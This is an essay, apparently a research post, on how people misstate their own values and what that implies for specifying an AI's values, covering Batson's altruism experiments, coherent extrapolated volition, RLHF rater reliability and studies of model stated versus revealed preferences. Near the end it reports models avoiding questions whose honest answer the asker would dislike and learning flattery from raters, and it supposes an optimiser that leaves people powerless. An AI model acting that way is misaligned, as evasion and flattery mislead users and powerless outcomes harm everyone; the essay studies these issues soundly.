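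But the father may have been tailoring his reasons to a headteacher, and the philosophers may be tailoring theirs to an audience too. For instance, a charity worker who wants a donation from a hard-nosed businessman may talk about his reputation when she is thinking only of the people he could help.

We can partly avoid this problem by looking at reasons that weren't written for an audience, such as those in a diary, or by seeing how people respond when a reason turns out to be false. If the charity worker learned that giving didn't help the businessman's reputation, she would look for another argument, whereas someone who really valued altruism for its rewards would lose interest in it. The order of justification is therefore better evidence about a person who is deciding what to do than about one who is trying to persuade.

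### What conduct can show

Yudkowsky tests the two philosophers by whether they hold doors open for old ladies. Conduct is harder to fake than argument, but one act can have several motives. *Four Motives for Community Involvement* (Batson, Ahmad and Tsang, 2002) distinguishes motives by their ultimate goal: one's own welfare (egoism), another person's welfare (altruism), a group's welfare (collectivism) or upholding a moral principle (principlism). A man might hold the door to impress a colleague, to spare the woman some effort, to keep his neighbourhood friendly, or because he believes that one ought to, and the act would look the same to a passer-by in each case.

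To separate them we have to change the situation and see whether he still does it. C. Daniel Batson and other colleagues spent years doing this in the laboratory. They had found that people who feel more empathy for someone in need help more, and they wanted to know whether such people help for the other person's sake or for their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out how they tested the selfish explanations one at a time:

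| Selfish explanation | What the experimenters did | Result among people with high empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Helping ends the unpleasant feeling of watching someone suffer | Gave them an easy way to end it without helping, such as leaving the room | They helped as much |
| Other people will punish those who don't help | Let them believe that their choice would be secret | They helped as much |
| Refusing would make them feel guilty | Told them that few others had volunteered, which should lessen guilt | They helped as much |
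| Helping earns a private glow of satisfaction | Compared their moods when they did and did not do the helping themselves | Mood depended on whether the person still needed help |

An egoist can still object that people may not have believed leaving the room would stop their distress, because they would go on thinking about the victim. The entry cites a further experiment that tested this objection, and the results favoured Batson. People may also have believed that only helping could end the distress, which researchers could test separately. Testing selfish explanations one at a time also doesn't rule out that someone has several selfish motives, each strong enough on its own to make them help. The entry nevertheless calls the experiments "very bad news for psychological egoism", which seems fair, because the selfish account now needs a new assumption for each result. The experiments don't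 show how often people feel this kind of empathy, so they don't count against predominant egoism.

Economists have also studied the private glow of giving by looking at whether donors give less when others give more. Donors who care about what a charity achieves should cut back, while those who want the glow have no such reason to. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie found some sign of both motives in a giving experiment, but the desire for the glow was weak, and altruism largely explained why people gave.

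*What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* offers a less flattering explanation of anonymous gifts to strangers: people evolved to be generous at a first meeting because meanness might put off a useful partner. People do give less when an experiment makes their privacy more convincing, which is evidence that reputation matters to many donors. But explaining why generosity evolved does not explain what a generous person wants. Parents may love their children because love helped their ancestors' genes to spread, but few parents are trying to spread their genes when they care for a child.

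Conduct can also differ from what people say about themselves. *Is costly punishment altruistic?* found that altruistic kidney donors did not rate themselves as more altruistic or empathetic than a control group did. The researchers suggest that the questionnaires may be at fault, because they ask people to compare themselves with the average person, and donors may misjudge the average. Either way, the result gives Yudkowsky some support for trusting conduct over self-description.

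### Why claim to be selfish?

People sometimes exaggerate their selfishness, even though most would rather look kind. In *The norm of self-interest*, the psychologist Dale Miller (2001) proposes that Western cultures have a norm that self-interest both is and ought to be a powerful motive. This norm leads people to act and speak as though they cared more about their material interests than they do. Ylikoski explains that listeners tend to believe a selfish reason, because nobody would invent one, but suspect that an unselfish reason hides something. A volunteer may therefore find it easier to say that the work is fun or looks good on a CV.

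The best-supported part of Miller's theory is that people overestimate how selfish others are. In *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, Lyu, Ho and colleagues (2021) repeated two of his studies with 800 Americans and 799 Britons, asking them to report their own intentions and estimate other people's. Participants overestimated how much payment would affect others' willingness to give blood, by 0.59 standard deviations in one sample and 0.57 in the other. They also overestimated how much being a smoker determines people's views on smoking policy, by 0.75 and 0.84. These are medium to large effects. But the studies measured what people say they would do, and Epley and Dunning's participants overrated their own goodness when predicting their own behaviour. Ylikoski also cites games in which players can trust a stranger with money. On average, players expect 45 to 60 per cent of strangers to honour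 that trust, but 80 to 90 per cent do.

None of this shows that people misdescribe *themselves*, but John Holmes, Miller and Melvin Lerner came closer to showing it in 2002, in experiments that Jain describes in *Altruism in Disguise* (2003). They asked people to donate either to children with severe emotional problems or to a children's softball team that needed equipment, and offered some of them a candle in return. People gave three times as much to the children with emotional problems when they got a candle, but the candle made no difference to what they gave the softball team, so they evidently didn't want the candle itself.

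In a second experiment, the candles cost $3, of which $1 went to the cause. The researchers described this price to some people as a bargain, to others as the market price, and to others as above the market price, for altruists. The description had no effect on sales when the money went to the softball team. When it went to the children with emotional problems, candles described as a bargain sold best and those described as priced for altruists sold worst. Holmes and his colleagues concluded that the purchase gave people an excuse to act on their compassion without looking naive or taking on an open-ended duty to help again.

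According to Ylikoski, later studies confirmed the basic results but not this explanation. One team showed that suggesting an amount to give worked about as well as offering a gift, so donors may use the candle to judge how much is appropriate. That doesn't obviously explain the second experiment, where everyone paid the same price. Gifts also don't always help. *Another reason for the counterintuitive effects of thank-you gifts on charitable giving* discusses an influential finding that offering donors a gift lowers donations.

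Stating the selfish reason can also backfire, so perhaps a selfish excuse works best when nobody mentions it. Feiler, Tost and Grant (2012) found that university alumni were less likely to donate when a request stressed both selfish and altruistic reasons than when it stressed either alone. Two further experiments with undergraduates found the same effect on intentions to donate, and one of them traced it to people noticing the attempt to persuade them.

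If Holmes and his colleagues are right, the man Yudkowsky met was using his philosophy to make his concern for others look like self-interest, just as their donors did by buying a candle. But the donors never said they were purely selfish, and nobody asked them what they believed about their motives.

Some evidence also counts against Yudkowsky's opening claim that a philosophy of selfishness has no effect on behaviour. Economics courses often teach students to model people as self-interested, and in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan reported several studies suggesting that economists behave more selfishly than other people. They acknowledged that this alone doesn't show the teaching is responsible. Ylikoski, reviewing later work, finds that economics students often, though not always, act more selfishly than others, and that selfish people may simply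 be more likely to choose the subject. If the teaching does contribute, people who profess selfishness for long enough may become as selfish as they say they are.

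## What follows for specifying the values of an AI?

The man who called himself purely selfish was probably wrong about his values, but the error did little harm because he didn't live by his theory. Yudkowsky worried more about people who wanted to build such a theory into a machine. He replies to them in *Fake Utility Functions*, where he partly blames himself for their confidence. He had used the word "supergoal" for whatever an AI steers towards, and some readers took this as encouragement to look for the greatest goal.

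### Complexity and parental love

In Yudkowsky's example, somebody proposes that a superintelligence should maximise complexity. He asks them what would happen to a mother's love for her children. The proposer answers that the parent-child relationship is very complicated, so a superintelligence that valued complexity would encourage it.

A machine that really maximised complexity would check whether anything was more complex than families, and something almost certainly is. Computer scientists often measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and by that measure random noise is more complex than any family. The proposer could choose a different measure, but he would then have to show that a superintelligence could make nothing more complex out of the same matter. If he keeps changing the measure until families score highest, he is choosing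 it because he cares about families. He started with a conclusion he liked, as did the man who wanted converts and then looked for a way to profit from them.

The proposer's defence also justifies his values in the wrong order. Someone who valued only complexity would say that parental love is good because it is complex, and that a simpler love would be worth less. He instead says that complexity is good because it protects parental love, which suggests that he values love more fundamentally. Yudkowsky adds that this argument is more persuasive, since complexity sounds nicer if it leads to love.

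The proposer might only be answering in terms that Yudkowsky will accept. We can check by asking the proposer whether he would still want to maximise complexity if doing so ended parental love. Most people would presumably say no, but not everyone would. In the *SEQ RERUN* thread on *Fake Utility Functions*, a later online discussion, one reader claimed to value happiness alone. The reader accepted that maximising it would end life as we know it, and thought a very happy result was good enough even if nothing intelligent remained. The reader's defence gives Yudkowsky no grounds for calling that morality fake, so he would have to object to the goal itself.

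### How many values, and what if one is missing?

Yudkowsky also claims that people have a great many values, that leaving one out of a superintelligence could be disastrous, and that only a person's own morality will reliably reproduce their decisions. *Fake Selfishness* and *Fake Morality* support these claims much less than they support his diagnosis of the proposer.

The two posts can show that someone has at least one value besides the one they state. This refutes the claim that they have a single principle, but it does not show whether they have two values or a thousand. To argue that people have many, Yudkowsky relies on evolutionary psychology. He thinks evolution left people with many separate desires. For example, a mother does not love her daughter because she has worked out that it serves some further purpose, and a child's love for a parent does not derive from the mother's love.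 His view is plausible, although desires with separate origins could be similar enough for one short description to cover several of them.

The danger of leaving something out depends on the machine. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a device that brings about any outcome its user can specify. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so he tells the device to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. A firefighter given the same instruction would have carried her out, because he already cared whether she lived. The disaster requires both an omission and a powerful machine with no other values to make up for it, and neither post is about such machines.

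Some omissions would also matter less than others. A superintelligence that ignored our fondness for fireworks might make the world duller, while one that ignored our wish to run our own lives might keep us safe, comfortable and powerless. Yudkowsky says only that a single omission *could* be disastrous, but that is still a good reason for caution, because a designer may not know beforehand which omissions are harmless.

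The claim that only a morality reproduces its own decisions is close to true by definition, since any rule that always produced the same decisions would be another way of stating that morality. This leaves open whether the rule could be short. Yudkowsky compares looking for one to compressing a large computer file to ten bits, but some large files compress well. A program much shorter than its output can print a million digits of pi. Whether morality can be compressed this way depends on whether its parts have a common source, so the claim that no short rule would work rests on the same evolutionary evidence as the claim that we have many values.

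### From misstated values to written goals

People who are wrong about their own values still act on the values they really have, which stop them when following their theory would mean doing something awful. An AI built to follow the theory would have nothing to stop it, so the same mistake could do far more harm in an AI than it does in a person.

Designers may also fail to foresee the error, because they tend to imagine the machine doing only what they would do themselves. Yudkowsky thinks the group selectionists made this mistake. When researchers put animals under pressure to keep their numbers down, the animals turned to cannibalism instead of breeding less.

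Designers should not necessarily replace people's stated values with the values they act on. The employer who unwittingly favoured a candidate from her home town may believe in treating all applicants equally. If so, she would probably want a hiring system to treat them equally, even though she didn't.

Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Complexity of value* draws a narrower conclusion, that there is no simple *and non-meta* solution to an AI's preferences. This rules out a short list of things for the AI to want, but not a short instruction to find out what people want.

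### What people would want

Yudkowsky proposed an instruction of that kind three years before the two posts, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes largely agree.

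A harder case shows how this differs from following people's operative values. Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, and his stated reason is a rationalisation. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of what Fred "would want", even though hatred guides Fred's conduct. By the same reasoning, the employer's belief in equal treatment should take priority if she would stand by it after learning about her bias.

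The further an extrapolation goes, the harder it is to check. Yudkowsky would require less agreement for the AI to hold back than to act, and would have it stop or call a programmer if people's wishes proved too contradictory or unpredictable. He would not give people the same permission to overrule each other. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer, because people are too inclined to meddle in others' lives "for their own good".

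Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, used psychology to argue for the same kind of solution. In one experiment they describe, men looked at photographs of two women and chose the more attractive face. The researchers then handed each man the photograph he had chosen and asked him to explain his choice, but sometimes they secretly gave him the other one instead. Few men noticed, and those who didn't readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. Some praised a smile when the woman they had picked looked solemn. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that people infer their own desires much as they infer other people's, and often get them wrong. They therefore recommend extrapolating people's values rather than writing down the ones they have now.

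The experiment is good evidence that people invent reasons for their choices, as Yudkowsky suspected of the man who preached selfishness. It is weaker evidence that they are wrong about what matters to them. A man who gives the wrong reason for preferring a face may still know that he loves his children. If people are ignorant of their values, that is also a problem for extrapolation, which has to start from some account of those values. Muehlhauser and Helm list several open questions, including how to extract a coherent set of values from a human brain, whose values to extrapolate, and how far different people's values would converge.

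### Why conduct is not enough

An AI might instead learn what people value by watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this cannot work without further assumptions. They model a person as a *reward function* R, which gives each option a number, and a *planner* p, which turns those numbers into behaviour and includes all the person's errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

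Suppose Ana can have cake or salad, and takes the cake. At least three accounts of her fit:

| What Ana values | How she chooses | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
| Cake 1, salad 0 | Takes the option with the highest number | Cake |
| Cake −1, salad 0 | Takes the option with the lowest number | Cake |
| Cake 0, salad 0 | Takes cake whatever the numbers are | Cake |

A helpful AI would bring her cake if the first account is true and salad if the second is. If the third is true, it makes no difference which it brings. A dieter who values her health but gives in to cake every evening looks much the same from outside as someone who always picks what she values least, even though the second person sounds absurd.

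More observation doesn't help, because the same trick works for any behaviour in any number of situations. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the observer already knows everything the person would ever do. Preferring the simplest account doesn't help either, because the second row only reverses the values and the way of choosing in the first, which adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of someone's values and biases would be longer than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it.

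This also limits Yudkowsky's method. When he infers people's values from what they would do in altered circumstances, he assumes that they are reasonably good at pursuing what they want. The assumption is sensible, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they must share assumptions of this sort. But an AI can't learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. A designer might decide for it which of Ana's actions to trust, for instance by telling it that eating the cake was a lapse if she regularly regrets it and asks her flatmate to hide the cake.

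### Do language models weaken the argument?

Developers today train language models on vast amounts of human text and then on people's ratings of their answers, rather than writing a utility function by hand. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this should make Yudkowsky and his colleagues more optimistic. They had said it would be hard to specify a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what its users meant. Barnett expected programmers would soon be able to get an adequate function by asking a model whether an outcome was good or bad.

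Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements. He said the hard part is getting it to *prefer* what people value. In a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024, he wrote that the complexity of human values matters because it makes the preferences we need to give an AI more complex. Another critic of Barnett said that an AI could also phone a random person and ask what is good, and nobody would call that a breakthrough. One of Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger on the phone would be slower than the AI and know little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the AI's own thinking.

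From the start, Barnett accepted that knowing values is different from caring about them. A year later he restated his case, saying that language models both understand instructions and usually carry them out as the user intended. This is evidence about what models do as well as what they know. But it comes from systems that people can still correct. One commenter argued that the real test is whether much more powerful AIs would care about our preferences *robustly*, even when pushed far harder to achieve a goal.

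The diagnosis in *Fake Utility Functions* still holds if Barnett is right, since maximising complexity is still a bad idea. But his argument weakens the claim that a usable account of human values is very hard to obtain, because a model can learn thousands of human judgements without anyone reducing them to a principle. However, a model that learns from what people write and how they rate answers can also learn their mistakes about their own values.

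### The people who rate AI answers

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) looked for such mistakes in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first said how important it was to them that an AI's answers have each of seven qualities, such as being factual, creative or safe. They then put questions to up to four models at a time and scored each of the 29,347 answers from 1 to 100.

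Features the survey never mentioned, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were linked to the scores at least as strongly as the researchers' text-based measures of the seven qualities were. People who prioritised a quality did not favour answers that scored higher on the matching text measure, but they did favour answers from models that *other participants* had rated highly for that quality. So they may have known what they wanted, and the text measures may have failed to capture it.

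People who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their scores, but people's general priorities did not predict how much weight they gave it. The man in Yudkowsky's "Fake Selfishness" also misdescribed his values when he spoke in general terms. A designer would probably learn more by asking people about particular answers than about their principles.

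Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains one model to predict people's ratings and then adjusts another to produce answers that would rate highly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of these ratings reflect no preference at all, because people asked for an opinion tend to give one whether or not they hold it. In an analysis of PRISM and a second dataset about harmful content, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

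Removing raters will change some close verdicts by chance, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction. If they are right, some raters have no operative value on the question to misstate. Other raters may depart from their own judgement on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites earlier work in which people who believed their answers would shape a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgements to teach it better norms. Like the employer with the home-town bias, they may want the machine to follow their principles rather than their habits.

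### What models say and what they choose

Researchers have begun to compare what models say they value with what they choose. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models about general principles and then gave them concrete scenarios. For example, a model might say whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then decide whether to divert a runaway trolley.

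*Mind the Gap* (2026) finds that the gap between models' stated values and their choices depends heavily on which answers researchers allow. When models could answer the abstract questions neutrally, the two matched much better. When they could also stay neutral in the concrete scenarios, many kept answering "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation fell to around zero or below. Some of the apparent inconsistency may therefore come from forcing models to choose between options they rank about equally.

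Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a model deciding about an imaginary trolley faces no consequences, so its answer is still only a statement. They had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. In one experiment, each model saw two questions, picked one and had to answer it. The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. Having such an answer lowered a question's rating by 310 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, so a model would pick that question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 per cent of the time.

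The models did not necessarily lie when they had to answer such a question, and in ordinary use the user chooses the question. The experiment by Wang and colleagues also doesn't show that the models misdescribe themselves, because it measured only choices. But a developer who wants a candid model would learn something from these choices that the model's own account of its values might not reveal.

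### Written values and judgement

Developers still write values down, though seldom as a single goal. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, describes how the company wants its models to behave. It combines general principles with firm rules and examples.

The Model Spec puts great weight on following what users and developers intend. This is closer to the "meta" solution that Arbital leaves open than to another One Great Principle, because it directs the model to whatever those people want, within limits set by OpenAI. A model that follows intent has to treat an instruction as evidence of what someone wants, much as Fred's request for box A was evidence that he wanted the diamond.

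Written principles alone cannot settle every case. If a novelist asks whether her weak manuscript is ready to send to publishers, an honest answer would be no, and a kind one might soften the news. The model has to judge how to be both honest and kind, and it learns that judgement partly from people who may reward flattery while saying they want the truth.
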